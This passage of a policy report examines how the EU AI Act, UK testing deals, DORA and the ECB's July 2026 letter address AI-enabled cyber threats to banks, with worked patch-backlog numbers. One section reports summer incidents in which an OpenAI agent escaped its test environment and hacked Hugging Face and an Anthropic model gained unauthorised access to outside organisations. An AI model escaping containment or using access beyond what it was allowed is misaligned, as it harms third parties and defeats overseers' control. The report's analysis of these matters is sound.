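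The deadline is the fourth quarter of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published the blueprint by early December.

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, will let organisations try out AI for cyber defence on the EU's planned testing platform, partly using simulated critical infrastructure. Participants will need their own access keys for the models and will pay their own costs. The central bank could use the platform to safely test a copy of its payment system, but it would have to get the model from somewhere else. The Commission keeps this work separate from checking whether models comply with the AI Act.

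### Britain's voluntary agreements

Britain has relied on working relationships with developers. In a voluntary memorandum described by DIGIT, Anthropic agreed to work with the government through the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) followed in December. Google DeepMind (2025) said its partnership with the institute included joint publications and shared access to its models, data and ideas. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant to inform governments about the risks of AI and help the companies strengthen their security. In return, the companies therefore get free work by experts who try to break their safeguards.

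This exchange gave the institute unusually deep access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public, and internal security information. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. A tester who gets the model only after launch can still find problems, but safeguards are easiest to change before then.

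The arrangement proved unreliable a year later, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. At about the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

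White House officials asked both companies to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had examined them, according to a Politico report relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said this was "because they’re American companies". Anthropic declined to comment, so it is not certain that the request explains its decision on Mythos 5.1.

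On 12 October, Britain announced that pre-release testing would continue. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited close work with the United States, as Stan reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). When asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

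The British agreements give the institute's small team of evaluators deep access to models, and the institute passes on what it learns to British banks and hospitals mainly as advice. The EU blueprint is supposed to open models to many defenders, most of whom need less powerful access. The EU has also been more open about its plans. When a British MP asked in January which companies had provided models before release, Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Secrecy may reassure developers, but it makes it hard for British companies and other governments to know which models anyone has checked.

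### Theft and unequal access

Developers and the US government object to wider access because every new user is another person an attacker can bribe or hack. The danger is real even with a small group of partners, as outsiders showed when they got into Mythos on the day it was announced.

How much an extra user adds to the risk depends on what that user receives. Someone who works with a model on the developer's servers has an account but no copy of the trained parameters, so a thief who steals the account can misuse the model only until the developer notices and closes it. Logging and strict limits on who may log in reduce this risk further, but they cannot recover an exploit that has already got out. The objection that extra users add risk therefore remains strong for direct use, and strongest for models without safeguards. It is fairly weak for briefings and test results.

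Withholding access also hurts defenders, because attackers do not wait for the best model. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model and its own custom software. But this example also weakens the case for giving authorities Mythos, because if older models are good enough for attackers, they may be good enough for much of the defensive work too. According to CISO Community's summary, existing models can produce comparable results when skilled security experts use them. The central bank could start checking its own code with such a model today, but it should keep pressing for Mythos, because otherwise it cannot find out which weaknesses only the stronger model would detect.

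The other main objection is that selective access divides markets by giving the chosen firms an advantage. JPMorganChase was a launch partner in April, while European banks were still waiting for access in mid-May. This advantage shrinks when partners report flaws in common products, because every customer gets the fix. But the chosen bank still benefits from having searched its own code first, and it can tell clients that it has. RUSI warns that trusted status is commercially valuable to AI developers too, which gives them a reason to please the government that grants it. Those left out will also turn to other developers. According to heise online, BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with the French developer Mistral AI to prepare for powerful cyber models.

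Vetting will always exclude somebody, and RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting. Its complaint is about who sets the tiers, whether the criteria are public, and how an excluded organisation can challenge the decision. Published criteria would address much of this, especially if excluded organisations could ask for a second decision. A foreign authority can also ask for access through a public body that serves a whole sector. If a national cyber agency ran supervised queries for every bank in the country, the developer would have only one new partner to secure, and no bank would gain a head start over its competitors.

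## How far do AI laws reach a developer based in another country?

Voluntary access lasts only as long as the developer and its home government want it to. A law can compel a developer, but only if it applies to that developer. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign developers that place their AI systems or models on the EU market.

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Placing on the market means supplying the model there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. This basis for jurisdiction is narrower than the effects doctrine. A criminal in a third country might use an American model to shut down a Portuguese hospital, but if nobody had supplied the model in the EU, the damage alone would not bring its developer under the Act.

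高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, notes that one clause of the EU AI Act also covers foreign providers when organisations in the EU use the output of their AI. That clause applies to AI systems, meaning finished applications, whereas the duties that matter most for dangerous capabilities are in a separate chapter on models.

A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. This gives the Commission a contact in the EU, though the model and most of the people who built it stay abroad.

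The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the risks developers must address include cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

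A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, that X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

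The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The later deadline does not apply to recent models such as Claude Mythos Preview.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's powers as a sequence that starts with a demand for documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

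The power to evaluate suits a foreign regulator well because the Commission can use it without entering a laboratory in California. The Act lets the Commission request access, including to source code, over a remote connection or by other technical means. An implementing regulation, published in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers how developers must grant this access and how the Commission picks independent experts. It has been in force since 10 August. The Commission cannot take a model by force, but it can fine a developer for refusing access.

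Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million.

According to the European Commission's answers to developers' questions, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these fall short. But it soon began sending formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers before the Office, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

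In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) links the requests to incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

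By early December the Commission was preparing its first formal cases, against the same two companies. Faisal (2026) reported in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the cases could open that month or in January. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still reviewing the companies' answers. So far it has used its power to ask questions, and nobody knows how a developer would respond to an order to change a model.

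### A model on sale, a model for partners and a model kept in-house

If a developer sells a frontier model in the EU, the Commission can demand test results on the model's hacking skills, run its own tests and require better safeguards. The developer is also more likely to respond because it has European revenue to lose.

Whether the Act covers a model that only selected partners can use depends on who the partners are. Agence France-Presse reported, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, that the 40 major companies with early access to Mythos Preview in April were all from the United States. Anthropic could therefore argue that it had not supplied the model on the EU market. The Commission might have replied that some of these companies used the model in their European offices, but it would have had to prove this. Anthropic's argument became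 much weaker when organisations in seven member states joined in June, because the Act sets no minimum number of customers and does not exempt free supply.

The Commission may have a better argument for Mythos 5, because it is the same model as Fable 5 with looser restrictions. The Act's duties apply to models, and a developer that sells the restricted version in Europe has arguably placed the underlying model on the market. It would then have to account for what the model can do without the restrictions. No court has ruled on this. The argument also depends on knowing which versions are sold where. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

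A model that its developer keeps in-house is the hardest to reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and another provision exempts testing and development before that point. However, a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even though a developer's purely internal use of its own model can otherwise be exempt. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover an in-house model until the developer launches it in Europe.

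The summer's incidents will test this, because they happened during the companies' own tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The answer probably depends largely on whether the model that escaped was already on sale in Europe. If it was, the developer can hardly rely on an exemption for work done before launch. To apply the Act to an unreleased model, the Commission would need a court to give the recital a lot of weight.

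The Commission would have to find out about an incident before it could take up the legal question. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

### Can the duties cover a service that Europe does not get?

On 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier noted that the company had committed to the Code of Practice. He said that "in this framework" it had to assess and mitigate risks from "a service that may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS.

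The Act's rule on who is covered does not support this. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), likewise describes the rules as covering models placed on the EU's internal market. Regnier could cite the article on systemic-risk duties, which requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, but that article applies to companies already covered by the Act. A developer selling a model in Europe must therefore consider dangers that arose while building it, but the article gives little basis for extending that duty to a different model that the developer does not sell there.

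The Code gives him more support. ASIS International notes that its security measures apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which includes the time before any sale. It is fair to tell a company that has signed that it promised to look at risks early. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act, and it cannot make the Act cover more models. Schwab and colleagues add that the Code binds only its signatories, and that a 2026 amending law removed the Commission's power to give such codes general validity.

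Regnier's claim reasonably describes what Anthropic had agreed to do, but it is weak as a statement of law. He also said that the company had already given the Commission "certain information", at a time when the Commission had no power to demand any. A developer's promise can therefore be useful to a regulator before any legal duty exists, at least while the developer wants good relations.

### How many other countries bind developers?

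Few foreign regulators have even this much law to work with. For their survey of August 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Five researchers worked from the original texts, with a cut-off of 30 July, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. They looked for rules in four areas:

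- assessing systemic risks;
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them;
- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result.

The sample contains 382 provisions from 101 documents. Only 85 of them, or 22%, are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions. These numbers measure the amount of text but not its strictness, because a section that requires a developer to test its model counts the same as one that requires a court to audit its software. The sample was also hand-picked and left out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules on models capable of hacking.

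None of the 127 prohibitions in the survey bans an offensive cyber capability. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident. Britain's twelve binding provisions all come from two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime, and none puts a duty on the company that builds a model.

Rules with little legal force can still influence companies. A Japanese expert told researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Such guidance probably works best on companies that deal with the ministry regularly, which a laboratory in San Francisco may not do.

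The survey's best-known finding is that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Yet the same paper lists Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as a binding evaluation provision that reaches the company that built the model. Both statements can be right. Article 30 is part of a statute in force and applies to developers, among other companies, but it requires them only to make an effort to have "high-impact" AI (AI for sensitive uses such as health care or lending) checked and certified before they offer it. A company that skips the certificate would be hard to penalise. Article 30 therefore does not force anyone to evaluate a frontier model in the way the EU's Article 55 does.

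Korea is the closest comparison to the EU. Schwab and colleagues describe it as the only other jurisdiction in the survey with general, binding duties on developers to assess and manage risk.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's framework act |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with the country | Model placed on the EU market | Conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users |
| Local representative | Required, except for some open-source models | Required of larger foreign companies |
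| Models with the strictest duties | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ operations, and also state of the art, and also able to cause severe harm |
| Testing | Mandatory for systemic-risk models | Effort to obtain certification for high-impact uses |
| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office | No reporting channel in the act |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

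Korea's AI act formally reaches further than the EU's, since it can cover conduct abroad that affects Korea, but the fine would be negligible for a frontier developer. The act also does not mention catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Developers of models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations have strict duties in the EU but none of the corresponding ones in Korea, so a Korean regulator could not simply rely on the EU's classification.

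### Do European rules change models elsewhere?

A country with weak laws might still benefit if developers built every model to European standards. Something like this happened with the EU's data protection law. To comply, companies rebuilt their systems for handling personal data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets.

Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI will follow the same path. Christoph (2026) thinks it mostly won't, because a developer can sell one model everywhere, with full documentation for European customers and minimal disclosure for the rest. This adds little cost once the model is built. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that signatories will follow the Code worldwide because customising a model for each market is expensive.

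They disagree less about frontier models than this suggests. Christoph accepts that European rules may eventually require changes to these models, and that those rules could then shape practice elsewhere if the EU specifies them early enough.

How far an AI law reaches a foreign developer probably depends on the measure it requires. Protection against theft is hard to limit to one country, because a thief who steals the model from an American data centre can use it against any country. A developer also needs to test a model for hacking skills only once, though it can share the results with the EU alone. Safeguards against misuse are easier to limit to one country. Anthropic offered one model under two names with different restrictions, and a company that can vary restrictions by customer can also vary them by country.

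A safeguard that applies only to European accounts does not protect Europeans from an attacker with an account in Brazil. A European rule on cyber risk therefore has to change the developer's behaviour worldwide to protect people in Europe.

### Leicht's case against trying

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, doubts that countries without a frontier developer can constrain one through domestic law. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, he thinks the AI Act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against the leading companies. He adds that regulation of foreign technology used to work when few politicians paid attention to it, but that many now pay attention to AI. He thinks international agreements will not help either, because the US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Leicht wants these countries to govern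 how people and companies use AI, and he considers attempts to constrain its development counterproductive.

Fining American companies can expose the EU to political pressure. Soares reports that after the Commission announced it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". The AI Office is also small for the work. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, and the Commission's request for 38 more depended on the 2027 budget.

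The delays are a weak argument because the 2026 amending law postponed the main rules for high-risk applications but did not change the August date for enforcing the rules on models, as Wilson Sonsini notes. The AI Office sent its first requests within weeks. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By early December, about four months in, the Commission was preparing formal cases but had not opened any.

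Schwab and colleagues reply that the published record cannot yet settle the question. They also find that most of the twenty jurisdictions have already done what Leicht recommends, since the great majority of their rules concern the use of AI. This suggests that few countries have tried to constrain developers, which would leave both sides with hardly any failures to learn from.

A more serious difficulty for Leicht is that rules on use restrain only people who obey the law. They can make a hospital careful about the AI it buys, but someone using a foreign model to hack the hospital will ignore them. Governing use can still help if it includes making the hospital harder to hack, but those defences have to work without any cooperation from the developer.

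Leicht seems most convincing about the Commission's harshest powers and least convincing about requests for information. A company loses little by answering questions, and Washington has little reason to object. An order to change or withdraw an American model would cause a much bigger fight. Model access falls in between. The White House has already asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. If it asked them to withhold models from the AI Office too, a developer would have to choose between defying its own government and risking a European fine.

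### When withdrawal does more harm than good

Even if the Commission won that dispute, it might regret restricting the model, because the order would stop lawful users more reliably than attackers. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that the power is one to restrict a model's availability "on the European market", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. A German bank that uses the model to search its own code would have to stop on the day the order took effect. An attacker outside the EU could carry on, and one inside it could use a stolen account, switch to another model or use exploits that the first model had already written. The bank would lose the tool when criminals had the most reason to look for flaws it had not yet fixed.

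The American export order in June led to a worldwide shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also cut off defenders, but it at least stopped attackers from using the models through Anthropic. A European order would not require a worldwide shutdown.

Withdrawal makes more sense when the danger comes from ordinary use, for instance if a model sold as an office assistant keeps breaking into other companies' systems. Removing the model from European offices then removes much of the risk to those offices. The threat of withdrawal can also work, because a developer that needs its European customers may repair the model for everyone to keep them. The threat is most useful before the Commission carries it out.

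The Commission would usually do better to restrict a model with strong hacking skills than to withdraw it. The developer could stop selling the model to the general public in Europe but keep it available to vetted defenders such as banks, hospitals and national cyber agencies. The Commission could also require the developer to check identities more strictly and close suspicious accounts faster, and press it to do so in every country.

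## What can financial supervisors require of the banks they oversee?

The AI Act protects a European bank only if an AI developer abroad changes what it does. A bank supervisor can act on the bank directly, without the developer's cooperation or knowledge, because banks need a licence to operate. It can order a bank to fix weaknesses, fine it, make it hold more capital and, in the worst case, withdraw its licence.

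A resilience mandate is a rule requiring potential victims, or their suppliers, to be able to withstand and recover from attack. European financial supervisors already had one, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. DORA has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Its duties are the same whether an attacker uses a foreign AI model, a European one or none at all.

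### What DORA requires

A financial firm must have a board-approved framework for managing technology risks. The law firm Linklaters notes that the framework must cover assessing and detecting cyber threats and responding to incidents. Board approval makes it hard for directors to treat a break-in as the IT department's problem. DORA also requires firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, such as a right to inspect a supplier that supports critical services.

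A firm must report major incidents to its supervisor, usually within a day of discovering them, and send fuller reports later. Reporting a threat that has not yet caused an incident is voluntary, so a bank that finds a dangerous flaw and fixes it before anyone exploits it does not have to file an incident report. Firms are still expected under DORA to plan how they would tell clients and the public about serious vulnerabilities.

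Larger or riskier firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing. Testers study how real attackers work, then try to break into the firm's live systems in the same way. Unlike the simulated networks used to test Mythos Preview, this can show whether staff notice an intruder. The normal interval is three years, so a bank that passed its test in 2025 might not face another until 2028. AI capabilities can change much faster than that. Within a few months in 2026, the best models went from sometimes breaking into a weakly defended test network to breaking into a better-defended one on every completed run.

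### The ECB's letter of 7 July

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, the chair of its supervisory board, sent their chief executives a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). According to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026), the letter also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. JPMorganChase therefore had to explain its defences like the other banks, even though it had early access to Mythos Preview.

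Buch described a long-term change that did not depend on any one tool, and she did not name Mythos. She relied on DORA's existing requirements. By 31 October, each bank had to submit an action plan stating what it would do, who was responsible, what resources they would have and when they would finish.

For the short term, the ECB wanted banks to concentrate on:

- protecting systems that outsiders can reach over the internet, including bought software and open-source components;
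- preparing to install fixes more often and in larger numbers;
- watching access records and network traffic more closely for signs of a break-in;
- checking whether technology suppliers are ready for faster repairs, and whether the bank's own budget and staff are sufficient.

Banks could use AI to search for flaws if they first assessed the risks and kept people in charge.

The structural measures will take longer. Buch asked banks to replace technology that its makers no longer support, or protect it in other ways. A sensible bank, in the ECB's view, "assumes that perimeter defences will be breached". Banks should divide their networks into sections, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others, and keep checking the identity of users and devices. They should also practise recovering from fast attacks on many systems at once, from ransomware and from the loss of a cloud provider.

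The letter sets no maximum time for repairing a critical flaw. The ECB left banks to review their own limits, including how often they install fixes. Banks differ enough to justify some freedom, but without a common limit it is hard to tell whether a plan is ambitious. The ECB said it would compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks, and that comparison could lead to a common standard.

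Buch's most useful demand may have been the least novel one, that banks deal "without delay" with weaknesses supervisors had already found, for instance in inspections and in a 2024 stress test of cyber resilience. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported in November that the ECB's latest annual review had exposed deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores. A deficiency can be minor, but so many poor scores suggest that supervisors' legal authority had not been enough to make banks fix their weaknesses.

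It is too early to say whether the action plans are any better, because the ECB had not published any results by 7 December, more than five weeks after the deadline. Buch said that day that the ECB was still reviewing the plans and would share its findings and good practices with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*.

### How other countries approached their banks

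The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury had already issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience in May, and CMORG, a British group that works on the financial sector's resilience, had published guidance for firms in June. Buch included both in the reading list attached to her letter. The British authorities addressed the sector publicly, whereas the ECB wrote to each chief executive and set a date for a reply.

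Britain also has a rule that helps banks choose between fast and careful repairs. For each important service, they must set a limit on how much disruption would be tolerable, and be able to stay within it. A bank that knows its customers can manage without card payments for two hours, but not two days, has some basis for deciding when to take the system down for repairs.

Sweden is outside the euro area, so the ECB does not supervise the parent companies of Swedish banks. Sweden's central bank and its financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, made their own appeal on the same day as the ECB. In Sveriges Riksbank's *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system* (2026), Finansinspektionen's head, Johan Almenberg, said companies "need to assume that disruptions will occur".

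Japan put more effort into getting banks access to the model itself, through Katayama's talks with the US Treasury. The ECB could not offer that access in its letter. A bank can use the model to find flaws in its systems, but this adds to the repairs it has to make, at least at first, and it still needs people to carry them out.

### Why the time for repairs is shrinking

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. The ECB's president chairs the board, which cannot give orders to banks. It adopted its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) on 25 June and released it on 7 July, together with the ECB's letter.

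Software makers have usually had about 90 days to fix a flaw before the person who found it made it public. Experts also needed days or weeks to write an exploit, which gave banks some further protection. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warned that frontier models can now write one in minutes or hours, and called the change a "collapse of defensive time buffers". It expected defenders to benefit from the same models eventually, but thought attackers would gain more in the short to medium term.

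The Board described three imbalances, or asymmetries:

- **Between jurisdictions.** The leading developers are outside the EU, which leaves European banks dependent on foreign companies and governments.
- **Between attackers and defenders.** AI makes attacks cheaper, whereas a bank has to keep its services running and follow its regulations while it repairs them.
- **Between rich and poor institutions.** Many security costs are much the same for a small bank as for a large one, and small banks find it harder to hire specialists. A weak bank can endanger others that are connected to it.

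The ESRB called for "adequate and proportionate access for the Union and its Member States" to new models, to reduce the imbalance between jurisdictions. It also warned that giving access only to some kinds of institution, or only in some countries, would fragment the EU's financial market. That risk is a good argument for the broad access criteria the Commission wants in its blueprint. The warning does not bind Anthropic or the US government, and the American export order was still in force when the Board adopted the warning.

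The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets supported the warning. A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that later in July they urged firms to move to continuous monitoring for vulnerabilities. But monitoring only finds vulnerabilities, and the ESRB was also worried about what happens when banks find more of them than they can repair.

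### A repair backlog after three months

Banks normally test a fix before installing it, because a bad fix can stop payments as effectively as an attack. The ESRB warned that if too many urgent fixes arrive at once, a bank may have to choose between leaving flaws unfixed and testing less.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a bank's engineers can fully test and install 100 fixes a week. In an ordinary year, 90 new flaws need fixing each week, so the engineers keep up. Then AI tools raise the number to 150. That two-thirds increase is much smaller than the jump in serious vulnerabilities that Epoch AI found in public records for April and May.

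The backlog now grows by the difference between arrivals and repairs. After 13 weeks it is:

(150 − 100) × 13 = 650 open flaws

If the engineers work through the list in order, a flaw added at that point will not be fixed for six and a half weeks. An attacker with a frontier model may need only hours to write an exploit for it.

The bank could halve its testing. Suppose the same engineers could then install 150 fixes a week, enough to prevent any backlog, but one fix in 100 caused an outage instead of one in 1,000. The bank could also halve testing only for fixes to systems that outsiders can reach. If half the new flaws are in those systems, it could install those 75 fixes each week and still have time to test and install 50 others properly.

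| Policy | Fixes per week | Open flaws after 13 weeks | Expected outages over 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every fix fully | 100 | 650 | 1.3 |
| Rush fixes only where outsiders can reach | 125 | 325 | 10.4 |
| Rush every fix | 150 | 0 | 19.5 |

Rushing everything removes the backlog but causes about 18 more outages. Whether that is worth it depends on how often attackers use the open flaws. Under full testing, the number of open flaws rises from 50 at the end of the first week to 650 at the end of the last. The weekly totals add up to 4,550 "flaw-weeks", where a flaw-week is one flaw left open for one week.

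If a break-in does ten times as much damage as an outage, the two policies lead to equal damage when the chance of a break-in is 1 in 2,500 per flaw-week. At that rate, the bank would have about 1.8 break-ins over the three months, equivalent to the 18 extra outages. The bank should keep testing fully if the chance is lower and rush if it is higher.

Frontier models therefore make slow repair worse. They increase the number of flaws a bank has to fix, and they make exploits easier to write, so each unfixed flaw is more likely to be exploited. Fully testing every fix could stop being the right choice for a bank from one year to the next, even if its engineers and software stay the same.

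Some real flaws are more dangerous than others, which favours the middle policy. The ECB likewise advised banks to begin with systems exposed to the internet. But the 325 flaws left under the middle policy are all inside the bank, where an intruder with a stolen password could exploit them. Dividing the network into sections limits how many an intruder can reach.

### Inspections and repairs need the same people

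In *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter sent to the ECB on 26 May, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) objected on the banks' behalf that inspections, penetration tests and questionnaires compete directly for the time of the specialists who do the repairs. At a meeting two weeks earlier, the ECB had already offered to consider some relief.

The association got part of what it wanted:

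| What the banks requested | What the ECB offered in July |
|---|---|
| Cancel the 2026 questionnaire on IT risk | Postponement from September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Delay inspections | Changes case by case |
| Delay threat-led penetration tests | No specific promise |
| Accept more downtime while banks install fixes | Support for faster repairs that keep services stable |

The ECB also said it might give banks more time for older repairs outside the priority areas if those repairs would need the same specialists.

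The objection is reasonable, but this kind of relief has a limited effect. Suppose an inspection takes up a tenth of the engineers in the example for six weeks. The bank would install 60 fewer fixes, and its backlog would reach 710 instead of 650. Postponing the inspection would help, but the backlog would still grow by 50 flaws a week. With full testing, the bank would need 50% more engineers to stop that growth, and even more to clear the backlog.

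A bank can usually free more staff by postponing its own projects. EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026) reports that HSBC has stopped all optional system changes and assigned all available technology resources to cyber defence until the end of the year. The bank said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

The ECB was probably right to treat the questionnaire differently from inspections. A questionnaire mostly collects what a bank already knows, so little is lost if it arrives five months late. Inspections and penetration tests can reveal weaknesses that the bank has missed, and banks have an interest in facing fewer of these checks. Because most lenders had deficiencies, a general pause would have left the ECB relying on the banks' own plans.

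The request about downtime deserved a clearer answer. A bank may be acting sensibly when it takes its payment system offline for a night to install urgent fixes, but its managers will hesitate if they expect criticism for the outage. The ECB asked for both speed and stability, and this example suggests that many banks will have to give up some of one for the other. The ECB could tell banks how much planned downtime it will accept for critical repairs.

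AFME also told the ECB that banks should be able to repair a vulnerability before disclosing anything about it, even to a regulator. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and the association asked for greater assurance that the ECB's own systems were secure. But if ten banks use the same product and the first to find a flaw stays silent until it has finished its own repairs, the other nine lose time to protect themselves. The bank could instead disclose immediately which product is affected and how urgent the problem is, and withhold the technical details until there is a fix.

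### What the banks cannot repair

If a flaw is in software that a bank has bought, the bank depends on the maker to write a fix. Until then, it can only disconnect the product or restrict access to it. The more a supervisor presses banks to fix flaws quickly, the more it matters whether software makers have duties of their own.

Outside suppliers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, and many of them are based outside the EU, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). A few companies serve many banks, so one break-in can affect several banks at once. DORA gives EU authorities some oversight of the most critical suppliers. Those authorities said they were discussing the new threat with these suppliers, according to ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026). Banks also need electricity,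 telephone networks and water, which financial supervisors do not control. AFME asked the ECB to press the regulators of those industries to act too.

A mandate on every bank may widen the gap between large banks and small ones, because they all need the same specialists at the same time and the largest can pay the most. Even HSBC has trouble keeping them. Butcher reports in *HSBC's entire team is focused on cybersecurity* that the Malaysian bank CIMB recently hired one of HSBC's senior security experts. The ECB's letter went only to the banks it supervises directly, so smaller banks depend on their national supervisors to make similar demands. Those supervisors could help more by arranging shared testing or a shared repair team than by asking each small bank for another plan.

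Banks also cannot deal on their own with attacks on many institutions at once. The ESRB considered defensive work by individual institutions insufficient, and said that no fully effective framework yet existed for containing the risk of simultaneous attacks. It wanted AI developers, software makers, security companies, banks and public authorities to respond together, but a financial supervisor can give orders to only some of them.

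Bank customers may therefore have to prepare for failures too. In early December, Britain's AI minister advised people to open a second bank account in case a cyberattack cut them off from their money (Woollacott, 2026, *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*). The advice is sensible as long as the two banks do not depend on the same technology supplier, but few customers can check this.

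## What can regulators require of software makers, infrastructure operators and DNA suppliers?

A bank cannot install a fix that the software's maker has not written. Like the leading AI developers, many software makers are outside Europe, but they sell to almost anyone. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 therefore makes fixing software a market-access condition, a duty a foreign company must meet to sell in a jurisdiction.

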